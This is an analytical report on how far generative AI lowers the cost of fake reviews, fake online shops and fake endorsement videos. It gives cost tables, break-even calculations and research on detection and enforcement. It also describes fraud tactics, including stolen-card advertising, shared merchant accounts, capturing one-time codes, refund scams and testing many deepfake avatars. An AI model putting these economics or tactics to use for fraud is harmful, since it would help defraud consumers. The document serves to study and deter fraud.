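P is the product's price and λ is the seller's gross margin, so 1 − λ is the cost, as a share of the price, of making the item that the recruit keeps. The other terms are sales tax (τ, 6.56%), PayPal's fee (f, 2.9%) and Amazon's cut (c, either 8% or 15% for almost all products). The average price was $33.

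The data do not include margins, so we assume a 60% margin and the lower Amazon cut. The seller then loses $13.20 on the goods and $5.76 on tax and fees, or $18.96 in all. The commission averages 94 cents across all products (15% of $6.24), which brings the total to $19.90.

AI can replace only the writing. The commission also covers the recruit's time and the use of an established account, so 94 cents is a high estimate of what the text costs. The text therefore accounts for at most 4.7% of the cost of a fake review.

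He and colleagues found that Amazon eventually deleted 43% of the reviews on products that had recruited fake reviewers, compared with 23% on other products. But half of these deletions came more than 53 days after the review was posted, and half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. About 21.5% of the reviews were therefore deleted within 53 days, which puts the useful survival rate at 78.5% and the cost per surviving review at about $25. These rates cover genuine and fake reviews together, and Amazon's deletions seemed well targeted, so fake reviews were probably deleted more often. If they were deleted at twice that rate, each surviving one would cost about $35.

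An LLM can write a review for about a cent, given that Squire paid at most 1.5 cents for an entire simulated conversation. Using an LLM cuts the cost per surviving review by $1.18, or less than 5%. The saving would disappear if AI-written reviews were slightly easier to catch, with 74.8% surviving instead of 78.5%.

### The cost of a review that anyone can post

Many review sites require only an account. On these sites, the text used to be a large part of the cost of a fake review. If a writer earns $6 an hour and spends five minutes on a review, the text costs 50 cents. A US phone verification adds 26 cents at the average price given earlier. The share of fake reviews that survive on such sites is unknown, so the table assumes 50% both before and after AI.

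| | Verified purchase, before AI | Verified purchase, with AI | Open site, before AI | Open site, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | $0.94 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| Account | Recruit's own | Recruit's own | $0.26 | $0.26 |
| Purchase | $18.96 | $18.96 | None | None |
| Total | $19.90 | $18.97 | $0.76 | $0.27 |
| Survival rate | 78.5% | 78.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Cost per surviving review | $25.35 | $24.17 | $1.52 | $0.54 |

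On an open site, AI cuts the cost of a fake review by a factor of about 2.8, and the account makes up 96% of the remaining cost. AI text would still lower the cost per surviving review if the survival rate fell from 50% to as little as 18%.

The account's share of a review's cost depends on how many reviews each account posts before the site closes it. With ten reviews per account, the cost of each review falls nearly fifteenfold, from about 53 cents to under 4 cents. AI may also make accounts look more trustworthy. In ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, Max Spero, who runs the detection company Pangram, describes AI-generated Yelp reviews that seemed to come from people trying to earn the site's "Elite" badge. An investigator of fake reviews adds that fraudsters want the badge because it makes their profiles look real. Fraudsters can therefore use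 cheap AI text to build some of the history that makes an old account expensive.

Fraudsters who use AI still seem to need people. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports that Singapore's competition regulator has accused one provider of selling fake reviews to about 100 businesses. The provider allegedly combined AI-generated text with reviewers paid through Telegram, and gave clients a dashboard for managing their ratings.

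The purchase requirement also protects sellers from rivals. To post a fake one-star review on a competitor's Amazon page, a seller would have to pay full price for the product and get none of it back, so He and colleagues expect few such attacks. On an open site, a fake negative review costs the same 27 cents as a positive one.

### How much review text AI writes

Detection companies have published several audits, and all of them benefit when the problem looks large.

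The Transparency Company, which uses software to find fake reviews, analysed 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services for a December 2024 report. According to ABC News, the company judged nearly 14% likely fake and was highly confident that AI had wholly or partly written 2.3 million, or about 3%.

Pangram ran its own detector on 30,000 front-page Amazon reviews of 500 best-selling products and flagged 909 (3%) as AI-generated (Spero, 2025, *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*). Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the others, and 93% were verified purchases. Best-sellers' front pages are an unusual sample, so the 3% rate may not hold for Amazon as a whole.

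Originality.ai, another seller of detectors, reports the steepest rise. Lambert (2025), in *1361% Increase in AI Temu Reviews From 2022 to 2025*, puts AI's share of reviews at 0.75% in 2022, 3.40% in 2023, 5.17% in 2024 and 10.90% in 2025. These are Trustpilot reviews of Temu itself, the Chinese shopping site, not of products sold on it, as the title might suggest. Originality.ai tested only reviews longer than 50 words.

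The 2022 figure of 0.75% gives a rough idea of how often the detector flags human-written reviews by mistake. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so people must have written nearly all of that year's reviews, and most of the flags were probably false positives. The 1,361% rise therefore starts from almost nothing, though 10.90% is far too high to be error alone. If Pangram's detector had the same error rate, about 220 of its 909 flags would be mistakes.

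None of these figures measures fraud, because some honest customers use AI to describe a real experience, especially when writing in a second language. Amazon and Trustpilot told ABC News that they allow this, while Yelp wants reviewers to write their own text. Cost estimates need to separate these honest reviews from fake ones, because a verified review that Pangram flagged may have cost a seller $19, or nothing if an ordinary buyer asked a chatbot for help. Spero argues that the distinction does not matter, because either way the reader may get an inaccurate picture of the product.

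Many fake reviews contain no AI text. The Facebook recruits of 2019 and 2020 wrote theirs before chatbots were good enough to help. In the Transparency Company's sample, about 10 million reviews, or 14%, were likely fake. Even if all 2.3 million AI-written reviews were fake, people would have written more than three-quarters of the likely fakes. Estimates of fakes vary much more widely than estimates of AI text. *Fake and misleading reviews*, a 2026 press release from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, cites an estimate that up to half of all online reviews are fake.

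### Why detectors weaken on unfamiliar text

In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) used six LLMs to generate 78,000 reviews of businesses, varying the prompts, writing styles and tones. They trained a detector on part of this collection and tested it on the rest. Its F1 score, which combines the share of AI texts it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was 99.98%. It performed worse on a different benchmark of Reddit posts, news and film reviews.

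The two results are consistent if the detector mostly learned patterns specific to those six models under those prompts. Fraudsters will use whichever model and prompt are convenient, and new models come out every few months. Reviews are also short, so a detector has less text to analyze. ABC News cites research by Yale professor Balázs Kovács, who found that people cannot tell AI-written reviews from human ones and that short texts can also fool some detectors.

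Small error rates matter because AI-written reviews are a minority. If AI wrote 30 of 1,000 reviews, a detector that catches 80% of AI text and wrongly flags 2% of human text would flag 24 of the 30, plus about 19 reviews that people wrote. Nearly half of its flags would be wrong, even though it would classify 98% of the human reviews correctly.

Fake reviews were hard to recognise from their wording even before AI. Hollenbeck, one of the researchers behind the Amazon study, explains in Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?* that paid reviewers have a strong financial incentive to sound authentic, so software trained on review text doesn't detect fakes well. Sherry He, another of the researchers, told ABC News that platforms should look at how bad actors behave instead of discouraging honest customers from using AI.

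### What a fake review earns

A seller with a $33 price and a 60% margin makes $17.16 on each ordinary sale after Amazon's 8% cut. A surviving review that costs $25 therefore has to bring in about 1.5 extra sales to break even. The break-even figures from He and colleagues, which leave out deletions, vary widely with the margin. A $25 product that costs $15 to make needs 2.4 extra sales per fake review, while one that costs $20 to make needs 8.1. Buying fake reviews is therefore more profitable for sellers whose goods are cheap to make.

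The researchers measured sales, not profit, though they call the strategy profitable. They estimated that average sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20 when recruiting began, and some of the four extra sales were the recruits' own purchases. Suppose a short campaign buys six reviews, roughly what a doubling of the weekly number implies. The campaign costs $119, so to break even the seller needs about seven extra sales to real customers on top of the six to recruits. At four extra sales a week, that takes a little over three weeks. If the effect lasts four weeks, the campaign earns about $52, or just under $9 per review. At a 40% margin, breaking even would take more than five weeks. Sales stayed higher for several weeks but fell after recruiting ended, so an average campaign probably made a modest profit or loss.

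Since August 2023, Amazon has placed an AI-written summary above the reviews, which changes this calculation. The software identifies the themes that reviewers mention most often, then judges whether opinion is positive using only the reviews that mention them. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) argues that this gives fake reviews extra weight. Recruits who barely know the product tend to praise general qualities, so their reviews resemble each other and match the common themes. In a set of reviews that earlier researchers had classified, fake reviews averaged four mentions of Amazon's keywords per ten reviews, compared with about two for authentic reviews and 2.6 for authentic five-star reviews.

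Zhai and Ching then looked at 16,851 products from Amazon's search results. They treated the 11% with a grade of C or worse on RateBud, a commercial site that rates the credibility of a product's reviews, as likely to have manipulated reviews. These products had more positive summaries than others on the same results page, even after the researchers allowed for star ratings. The suspect products' sales ranks also improved by roughly 20% relative to other products once the summaries appeared. On the logarithmic scale, the improvement was 0.18 to 0.23, roughly half to three-fifths of the 0.375 that He and colleagues attributed to fake reviews themselves.

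That is a large bonus for a feature that costs the manipulator nothing, but its size is uncertain. The products come from search results in September 2025, so the sample leaves out manipulators that had failed by then, which could make manipulation look more successful than it was. Suspect products and others followed similar trends until the summaries arrived, which is some evidence against this bias. The grades are also only a proxy for fraud. Zhai and Ching checked them by comparing products that Amazon sells itself, which rarely have fake reviews, with those of outside sellers. Among products above $100, where refunding the purchase is expensive, the difference in the summaries' tone disappeared.

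Zhai and Ching did not separate AI-written fakes from human-written ones. LLMs tend to produce generic praise, so their reviews may match the common themes even more closely than a recruit's do. If so, AI text would make a verified review more valuable while barely changing its cost.

### Fines as an expected cost

The expected cost of a fake review includes the possible fine multiplied by the chance of being fined. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has, since 21 October 2024, banned businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product, and from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's summary, and each fake review may count as a separate violation. Sites that only host the reviews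 are not liable.

If a campaign earns about $9 per review, a seller who expected to pay the maximum penalty on even one review in 6,000 would lose money. Actual enforcement has been much lighter. The FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies in December 2025. In April 2026 it brought a case against TruHeight, which sold supplements said to make children taller, alleging that employees and vendors had written some of its reviews and that customers had received free products or discounts for five stars. The FTC has since finalised a $4 million judgment, but the company and its two principals have to pay only $750,000 because they cannot afford the rest. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes a second case, filed in May, in which the Justice Department and the state of Illinois accuse Premium Home Service of advertising nonexistent local repair businesses and posting five-star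 reviews for them.

In 2024 the FTC sued the company behind Rytr, an AI writing tool, because some subscribers had used it to produce hundreds and perhaps thousands of reviews. The FTC later set aside its order against the company in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

The UK ban took effect in April 2025 and covers fake reviews as well as paid reviews without a clear label. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover without going to court. It first checked more than 100 sites that publish reviews and sent advisory letters to 54 firms, 90% of which then made changes. In March 2026 it opened investigations into Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists. The allegations range from asking staff to write reviews to leaving out one-star ratings, and the CMA has not decided whether any of the five broke the law. Cochrane (2026), who heads the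 CMA's consumer protection work, writes in *Direct consumer enforcement* that all five cases were still open in mid-October. The CMA had imposed more than £11.8 million in fines under its new powers since April, but Cochrane mentions none for fake reviews.

By a rough calculation, this adds only a few cents to the cost of one review. The Facebook groups of 2020 carried about 13,000 requests a day. At the same volume today, with one review per request, there would have been about 9.5 million fake reviews in the two years since the US rule took effect. TruHeight's $750,000 spread over them comes to 8 cents each. The cost per review could be higher, because sellers often post the same request in several groups. It could also be lower, because the count covers only Amazon and TruHeight was also paying for false health claims. Eight cents is negligible next to the cost of a $19 verified review,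 but it would add almost a third to the cost of a 27-cent review on an open site.

Sellers also do not share this average risk equally. TruHeight was an American company that the FTC could easily pursue, but most of the sellers in the Facebook groups seem to have been in China, where collecting a fine would be much harder.

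## Estimating the cost of a fake online shop

Unlike the text of a review, a fake shop's website is a fixed cost, so the useful number is how many orders the shop must take before someone shuts it down:

orders needed before removal = fixed cost ÷ net takings per order

Net takings are what the fraudster keeps from one order after the costs of refunds, laundering, advertising and customer service. A fake shop needs six things, and AI makes three of them clearly cheaper.

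| Item | Usual source | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Registrar, or an expired address with a good reputation | None |
| Site | Template, kit or ordinary shop-building service | Quicker to build and easier to vary |
| Product pictures and text | Copied from real shops | New pictures and text in any language |
| Customer service | Staff, or silence | Replies for a cent or two |
| Traffic | Adverts, search results, hijacked websites | Little |
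| Card payments | Account with a payment processor | Little, unless forged documents pass the processor's checks |

### How cheap copying already was

The largest well-documented case is a criminal network, run largely from China, that offered branded shoes and clothing at low prices and usually delivered nothing. According to *BogusBazaar* (Marx, 2024), published by the security company SRLabs, the network had used more than 75,000 domains, about 22,500 of which were active in April 2024. Since 2021 it had processed over a million orders, worth more than $50 million in total, from more than 850,000 victims, mostly in western Europe and the United States. The network took in less than the order total because some orders never led to a payment.

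A core team ran the servers and wrote the software, and franchisees ran the shops. The software set up each shop semi-automatically on WordPress, with its own name and logo. Because of this, and because a typical server hosted about 200 shops, adding another shop cost the network little more than a domain name.

The average domain brought in only about 13 orders, worth around $670 in all. A lack of visitors seems to have limited orders at most of these shops more than short lifetimes did. If the network had run at its April 2024 size for the whole three years, each shop would have stayed up for about 11 months and taken little more than one order a month. The network was growing, so the true average lifetime was probably shorter, but that does not seem enough to explain so few orders.

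Fraudsters without their own software can rent a shop builder. In *ScamMagnifier*, Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 97% of the fraudulent shops they analysed used Shopify, Wix or Squarespace. The shops copied pictures and text from legitimate retailers, sometimes including the "About Us" page. Gemini Advisory calls this approach "cookie-cutter" and says success depends mostly on quantity rather than quality.

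Kits make it even easier to create many sites. Lighthouse, a Chinese-language kit sold on Telegram, offers more than 600 templates imitating over 400 organisations, according to a lawsuit Google filed in November 2025, reported by the security news site Krebs on Security (2025). Customers can choose a text-message or e-commerce version, with licences lasting from a week to forever, according to the complaint as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Scam USPS and E-Z Pass Texts and Websites*. In 20 days, customers used Lighthouse to create about 200,000 fraudulent sites, which drew over a million potential victims in at least 121 countries (Burns Koven, 2026, *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*). Most of these sites were probably phishing pages posing as postal services or toll roads, so the figure shows how fast a kit can produce sites but is not a count of fake shops.

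TechSpot reports that those 200,000 sites together received roughly 50,000 visits a day. Over 20 days, that comes to about five visits per site. If 2% of visitors to a fake shop paid, there would be about one order for every ten shops. With so few visits, building the sites even faster would not have helped much.

### What AI adds

Microsoft's *AI-powered deception* (2025) makes the broadest claim, that fraudsters can now set up a shop in minutes instead of days or weeks, fill it with AI-written descriptions, images and customer reviews, and use chatbots to stall customers who want their money back. Microsoft gives no count or example of such shops, and its "days or weeks" applies to someone starting from nothing, unlike the BogusBazaar franchisees.

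In *PhishGen* (2026), researchers had commercial, open-source and uncensored LLMs build phishing websites, and kept the results offline. Laboratory tests like this can show what the tools are capable of, but not how many criminals use them this way or whether they earn more by doing so.

Most evidence of criminals building websites with AI comes from phishing. Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience* (2025) collects several examples. Proofpoint, a security company, has detected tens of thousands of malicious web addresses since February 2025 on Lovable, an AI website builder that also hosts the sites it builds. Some of the sites impersonated banks and delivery companies. Netcraft, another security company, reported in April 2025 that the phishing kit Darcula had added an AI feature that writes forms and translates them into any language.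 Recorded Future, which sells intelligence on payment fraud, says only that criminals can "likely" use these tools for fake shops. This inference is reasonable because a fake shop and a fake bank page need much the same software, but it doesn't show how many fake shops are built with AI.

Language was a smaller obstacle than Microsoft's and Netcraft's accounts suggest. Kotzias and colleagues used software to identify the languages of scam sites of all types in late 2023 and detected 96, though 63% of the sites were in English. Help Net Security's *Fake online stores look real, rank high, and trap unsuspecting buyers* describes an earlier scheme whose stores operated in several languages, including Dutch, English and French. AI translation probably reads better, which could raise the share of visitors who buy, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

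Variety in shop design could matter more. Bitaab and colleagues grouped screenshots of fraudulent shops by appearance and found the same pictures and layouts repeatedly, so investigators can easily use one shop to find others. A model that designs every shop from scratch removes that clue. Other clues remain, because the shops still have to take payments. The researchers' browser extension caught 59% of 86 fraudulent shops by looking at features of the site, and 77% when it also checked whether the shop's payment account had appeared on known scam sites, with two false positives each time.

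Better detectors may also make up for the variety. *ScamNet* (Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) reports that training an LLM specially for the task raised its detection rate from 22% to 96%, and that it could recognise fraudulent shops built on legitimate-looking templates. However, the detector for AI-written reviews did worse on unfamiliar text, and the same could happen here once the shops come from models not covered in the detector's training.

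### Traffic and payment accounts

AI does little about the two remaining items, and fraudsters spend most of their money and effort on them.

Shoppers have to find the shop. Using data from a technology company, Bitaab and colleagues traced 29% of visitors to adverts on Facebook and Instagram, 21% to Google adverts or search results and 9% to Bing. *Werbung für Fakeshops auf Online-Plattformen* (2025), by the German consumer federation vzbv, also names search engines and social media as the main ways shoppers reach fake shops.

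Some fraudsters avoid paying for traffic. BogusBazaar bought expired domains that Google already ranked well, and Marx told Information Age that the network seemed to rely on search engines. Help Net Security describes a scheme called Phish 'n' Ships that hijacked over 1,000 websites and redirected their visitors to more than 200 fake stores. Other fraudsters buy adverts with stolen cards, which makes the clicks nearly free until the platform closes the advertising account.

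The shop also needs a merchant account, which lets a business accept card or online payments. Payment processors ask applicants for business details, proof of identity and a bank account, so fraudsters reuse accounts across shops. Bitaab and colleagues found merchant accounts that a payment company linked to 14,394 fraudulent domains. Ten of the accounts served 55% of those domains, and one served 974. Recorded Future's *Brand impersonation, online ads, and malicious merchants help purchase scam network* describes a smaller network in which 71 shops shared 12 accounts.

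Recorded Future calls merchant accounts "costly to acquire" but gives no price, which is the largest gap in the estimate. AI might lower the price if cheap synthetic identity documents pass payment processors' checks.

### The break-even for two shops

The example compares a shop built from a template with one built by AI. Labour costs $6 an hour, as in the estimate for reviews. Installing the template takes two hours and copying the pictures and text takes half an hour. AI does each job for $1. A merchant account costs an assumed $500, and each shop bears about a sixth of that, as in the network of 71 shops.

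| Fixed cost | Template shop | AI-built shop |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and hosting | $11 | $11 |
| Building the site | $12 | $1 |
| Pictures and text | $3 | $1 |
| Share of merchant account | $85 | $85 |
| Total | $111 | $98 |

The average BogusBazaar order was worth about $50. If refunds, processing fees and launderers take 30%, $35 is left. *Ctrl+Alt+Deceive* (Kotzias, Pachilakis and colleagues, 2025) found that 4% of the IP addresses visiting a fraudulent shop reached the checkout page. If half of those shoppers paid, 2% of visitors placed an order, so each order took 50 clicks, which cost $25 at 50 cents a click. Answering the customer takes a person ten minutes, which costs $1. A chatbot does it for about 2 cents, slightly more than Squire's models cost per conversation.

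The template shop therefore nets $9 an order and breaks even at its 13th order, while the AI-built shop nets $9.98 and breaks even at its 10th.

Suppose each shop buys 100 clicks a day and lasts 15 days, the median for shopping scams in Kotzias and colleagues' data. Each receives 30 orders. The template shop costs $891 in total, including $750 for advertising, and makes a profit of $159. The AI-built shop costs $849 and makes a profit of $201. AI cuts the total cost by about 5% and raises profit by about a quarter.

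A fraudster who used to spend a 40-hour week building each site would have paid $240 for the work and needed 38 orders to break even. AI cuts that number of orders by almost three-quarters. But few large operations seem to have spent that long on each site. The people who gain most are probably beginners who could not have opened a shop without AI.

The break-even point also depends on the price of the merchant account. If the account costs $2,000 instead of $500, the template shop needs 41 orders to break even and the AI-built shop needs 36, and both lose money over 15 days. The ten busiest accounts in Bitaab and colleagues' data served about 785 domains each. Shared among that many shops, a $500 account would cost 64 cents per shop. AI would then halve the fixed cost per shop, from about $27 to $14, but lower the break-even point only from three orders to two.

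### Lifetime against the price of traffic

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Profits are for the shop's whole life, with two orders a day.

| | Orders to break even, template | Orders to break even, AI-built | Profit, template | Profit, AI-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days online, 50 cents a click | 13 | 10 | $159 | $201 |
| 7 days online | 13 | 10 | $15 | $42 |
| 42 days online | 13 | 10 | $645 | $740 |
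| 25 cents a click | 6 | 5 | $534 | $576 |
| 75 cents a click | Never | Never | −$216 | −$174 |
| Free traffic | 4 | 3 | $909 | $951 |

The price of traffic affects profit more than the shop's lifetime does. Halving the price of a click adds $375 to either shop's profit, while doubling the lifetime to 30 days adds $270 to the template shop's and about $300 to the AI-built shop's. Above 68 cents a click, the template shop loses money on every order, so staying online longer increases its losses. For the AI-built shop, the limit is 70 cents.

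The table probably also overstates the benefit of a long lifetime. Kotzias and colleagues found that scam domains of all types received on average 59% of their visits on their first active day, so later days may bring in fewer orders. Their figures come from 2023 and measure lifetime as the time between the first and last visit by one security vendor's customers. They exclude domains registered before that year, so some long-lived shops are missing. The mean lifetime of a shopping scam was 42.6 days, almost three times the median, because a minority lasted far longer.

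Fake shops generally last longer than ordinary phishing sites. Cyberwarzone's *Unit 42 Links Smishing Triad to 194 000 Malicious Domains*, a report on research by the security team Unit 42, says that more than 70% of the domains behind a large text-message phishing operation were active for less than a week. Fake shops don't message millions of strangers, and Ford Merrill, a researcher at the security company SecAlliance, told Krebs on Security (2025) that they "can go months without being shut down". Shops also survive longer because most customers realise they have been cheated only weeks later, when the parcel has not come. Until then, the bank sees a payment that its customer approved. Some shops are short-lived, however. Malwarebytes' *Inside a network of 20,000+ fake shops* cites a count of over 80,000 fake stores in the 2024 holiday season, many of which vanished or changed their names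 within days.

AI could be worth more to the fraudster than the table shows. In the base case it saves $42 over the life of the shop. If a unique design kept the AI-built shop online for three more days, it would bring in another $60. If a chatbot cut the share lost from 30% to 25% by persuading customers to wait or accept a partial refund, that would add $75. Bitaab and colleagues found that fraudulent shops already keep their official refund rates low by paying customers back directly or offering store credit, so a chatbot would automate something they already do. The three days and the five percentage points are invented, since nobody has published a measurement of either effect.

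Fraudsters can also take more from each customer. Many Lighthouse shops ask for a one-time code at checkout, supposedly to verify the payment. The fraudsters use the code to add the customer's card to a phone they control, then spend hundreds of dollars on the card. Suppose the shop charges for the order as well, one customer in three gives up the code, and the fraudster clears $150 from each of those cards. The average order then brings in $50 more, and the shop breaks even at its second order whoever built it. The fraudster can afford $1.68 a click instead of 68 cents, and so can outbid a shop that only fails to deliver.

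*Uncovering Black-hat SEO based fake E-commerce scam groups* (2025) found several groups of fake shops using a refund trick that Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency had warned about. The shop offers to return the customer's money through a payment app, then steals from the customer a second time by talking them into sending money instead. The trick requires a conversation with every customer who wants a refund, so an LLM could save these groups far more labour by handling those conversations than by building the shop faster.

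## Estimating the cost of a fake endorsement video

In the example above, the template shop lost money on every order once a click cost more than 68 cents. A false endorsement can help, because people are more willing to click and buy when someone they trust recommends the product. The estimate needed here is

cost per customer = ad price per view ÷ (click rate × purchase rate) + production ÷ customers won

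The click rate is the share of viewers who click, and the purchase rate is the share of those clickers who then pay. Production is a fixed cost that includes every version of the video, even the ones that fail.

### Who does the endorsing

Silverman (2026), in *The doctors weren’t real. The €400 million business was*, reported on advertising by a network of companies around Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian business that sells health apps and supplements. Reporters from seven newsrooms found more than 70 invented doctors and health experts in the network's ads and the articles they linked to. One ad quoted a gynaecologist and led to an article quoting an endocrinologist and a neurologist, under a fourth doctor's byline. All four doctors were invented, and all recommended the same diet app, which was real.

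Invented endorsers do not have to be experts. Harrison Dupré's *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* (October 2026) described a TikTok account full of AI-generated women weeping because a relative had discovered their weight-loss injections. Each picture came with a screenshot of a loving text message and, below it, a reminder from the advertised app. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) counted 232 Facebook accounts that share supposed health advice and have 81.5 million followers in total. Many of them are fronted by AI-generated doctors and healers.

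Other fakes use real people. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* includes two examples from December 2025. The Martin Lewis case was a fake news article promoting a cryptocurrency platform, and comments under it showed that some readers intended to use the platform. The other is a video in which a deepfake of a real public health expert recommends menopause supplements. The dataset cannot show how common such endorsements are, because its 112 items are fact-checks, most of them about politics, and only one is classed as a scam. According to Full Fact's *Revealed*, reporters had traced deepfakes of the late Michael Mosley, a British celebrity doctor, to the same supplement company that other fake experts were promoting.

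A third method is to take a real creator's video and change the voice or the person. Talker News' *Doc claims AI account stole her face and voice* (2026) reports that a dermatologist found an account that had copied dozens of her videos, used AI to make her sound American, and was using them to sell hair products. In "reskinning", as the trade calls it, the copier keeps the setting and movements but swaps in an AI-made person. *多位欧美创作者原创视频遭AI篡改，被用于产品推广和诈骗* (2026), the Chinese newspaper 新京报's summary of a BBC investigation, reports that a copy of a Norwegian dancer's video with a rabbit in his place got millions of views, more than the original. The account behind it was promoting a course on making money from AI content.

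### What a video costs

The best current price estimate comes from a Chinese advertising agency that the New York Times interviewed. Kaur's *Your Wife Won't Recognise You* gives the transcript. The agency has 40 employees and says it makes around 1,200 AI videos a day, or 30 per employee, at about $10 each. These are ordinary ads for brands on TikTok's shopping service, but a fraudster could presumably match the price. It is also the bottom of the $10 to $50 range that Group-IB found for deepfakes made to order.

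A human creator's fee has no standard level and rises with the size of the creator's following. Suppose an unknown presenter charges $200.

| Budget | Human presenter, $200 | Made-to-order deepfake, $50 | AI avatar, $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5 videos | 20 videos | 100 videos |
| $10,000 | 50 videos | 200 videos | 1,000 videos |

A twentyfold saving applies only to invented endorsers, where the alternative was to pay someone to perform. Fraudsters never paid the celebrities whose endorsements they faked. *Down the Bitcoin Funnel*, an earlier investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), found a London company steering people to investment brokers through fake news stories with made-up endorsements from the singer Adele and the footballer Marcus Rashford. Such stories cost very little to write, so a deepfake video may cost more than what it replaces,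 in which case it is worth making only if it persuades more people. Copying someone else's video was also free before AI, but the copy still showed the original creator's face.

A fake endorsement video can use AI for the voice alone. Of the 66 videos in the UK dataset, 21 had possible AI elements only in the sound, often a cloned voice over slides or muted footage. A cheap voice-cloning subscription is enough for this.

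### From views to customers

Suppose a platform charges $5 for a thousand views, 1% of viewers click, and 2% of clicks lead to a payment, as in the fake-shop example. Each click then costs 50 cents and each customer costs $25. A campaign of a million views costs $5,000 and brings in 200 customers.

| | Human presenter | AI avatar |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising per customer | $25 | $25 |
| Production per customer, one video | $1 | $0.05 |
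| Total per customer, one video | $26 | $25.05 |
| Production per customer, 20 videos | $20 | $1 |
| Total per customer, 20 videos | $45 | $26 |

AI saves less than 4% with one video and 42% with 20 versions of it. The 42% figure assumes the fraudster would otherwise have paid presenters for all 20.

Kilo's accounts give a rough check. The company reported revenue of €404.3 million for 2025 and spent about half of it, more than €200 million, on marketing. The reporters analysed more than 30,000 Meta ads. If each had cost €10 to make, production would have come to €300,000, or 0.15% of the marketing budget. At €200 each, it would have come to €6 million, or 3%. The network probably made more ads than the reporters analysed, but even five times as many at €200 each would have taken only about 15% of the budget.

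However, the average includes ads that hardly ran. Meta showed the ads in the sample more than 400 million times in the European Union in a year, or about 13,000 times each. At $5 per thousand views, that cost about $67 per ad, a third of the price of a $200 video. The true figure is higher because this estimate excludes the United States, which former employees said was the main market and for which Meta publishes no comparable count. Production can therefore be the largest cost of an ad that a fraudster tries out and drops, though it is trivial for one that runs for months.

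### What the "Scam Empire" paid for a victim

The strongest evidence on the cost of winning customers comes from internal files and recordings leaked from two call-centre operations that sold fake investments. OCCRP and more than 30 media partners published an investigation based on them, "Scam Empire", in March 2025. Qurium, a non-profit that investigates online abuse, examined how one of the operations, the Sapphire Network, found its victims. The network ran call centres in Israel, Bulgaria, Cyprus and Ukraine.

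According to Qurium's *THE HUNT*, the network left advertising to affiliates, who bought ads on Facebook, Instagram, X or Microsoft's MSN, often using the name of a celebrity such as Elon Musk. The ads promoted an invented product with a generic name, which hid the brand the call centre was using. Anyone who clicked reached a form asking for a phone number, and tracking software recorded which affiliate had sent them. An agent then rang and talked the person through a first deposit of about $250. The affiliate was paid only after that deposit.

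The network paid affiliates roughly $1,000 per depositor, four times the deposit. Qurium (2025) found rates of $1,250 for a Spanish victim and $1,350 for a Canadian one. About 7% of the people who filled in the form deposited money, so each completed form earned the affiliate around $70 on average. The network paid affiliates at least $11 million in 12 months.

According to Qurium, the network could afford a $1,000 affiliate fee because it expected to take at least $14,000 from the average victim. OCCRP's *Money Moves* (2025) suggests a lower average, reporting that the two operations took $275 million from at least 32,000 people, or about $8,600 each. The fee is 7% of $14,000 but nearly 12% of $8,600. The higher percentage fits better with Qurium's finding, from the payment records, that affiliates received at least 10% of the stolen money.

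A fee of this size lets an affiliate outbid most other advertisers. If 5% of the people who click fill in the form, each click is worth $3.50 to the affiliate, about five times what the template shop could pay. Video is a minor cost by comparison. An affiliate who makes 200 AI videos for $2,000 and brings in 100 depositors spends $20 on video for every $1,000 earned.

The $1,000 is a price, so it includes the affiliate's profit and some compensation for risk. Qurium calls it far above the market rate. *Deceptive Affiliate Marketing*, a study of the wider trade, collected 397,132 offers from 842 affiliate networks between March 2020 and December 2021 and plotted their commissions on a scale from 10 cents to $1,000. The Sapphire fee is at the top of that scale. Financial Mirror reports at least €1,000 for one victim's details, but its figure comes from the same leak, so it does not independently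 confirm the fee.

The Sapphire records go back to January 2021, so much of the activity they describe predates cheap, convincing video. If AI video has made victims easier to recruit, competition among affiliates should have pushed the fee below $1,000 since then, unless rising ad prices have offset the savings. No later records have come out that would show whether the fee has fallen.

### Many versions and quick replacements

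Cheap video also lets a fraudster make many versions and keep whichever sells. Timothy Caulfield, a health-law researcher at the University of Alberta, says in *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (The Star, 2026, republished from The New York Times) that brands can now inexpensively try a wide variety of avatars until one works.

Suppose one video in 20 is a hit, with a click rate of 3% instead of 1%, and the fraudster can find it only by showing each video to 10,000 people, which costs $50. Including production, each test costs $250 for a video with a human presenter and $60 for one with an AI avatar. A budget of $3,000 pays for 12 tests with human presenters, which have a 46% chance of finding at least one hit, or 50 tests with avatars, which have a 92% chance. The fraudster then spends $5,000 showing the best video to a million people. If 2% of clicks become customers,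 the campaign wins an average of 384 customers with human presenters and 569 with avatars. The cost per customer falls from about $21 to $14, not counting customers won during the tests.

That is a saving of a third, much more than the 4% from making a single video more cheaply. The saving would be larger if tests were free, but the views each test needs still cost the same, so a twentyfold fall in the price of video pays for only about four times as many tests. The gain also depends on how much the videos vary in performance. If all were equally effective, the $3,000 spent on testing would only add $15 to the cost of each customer.

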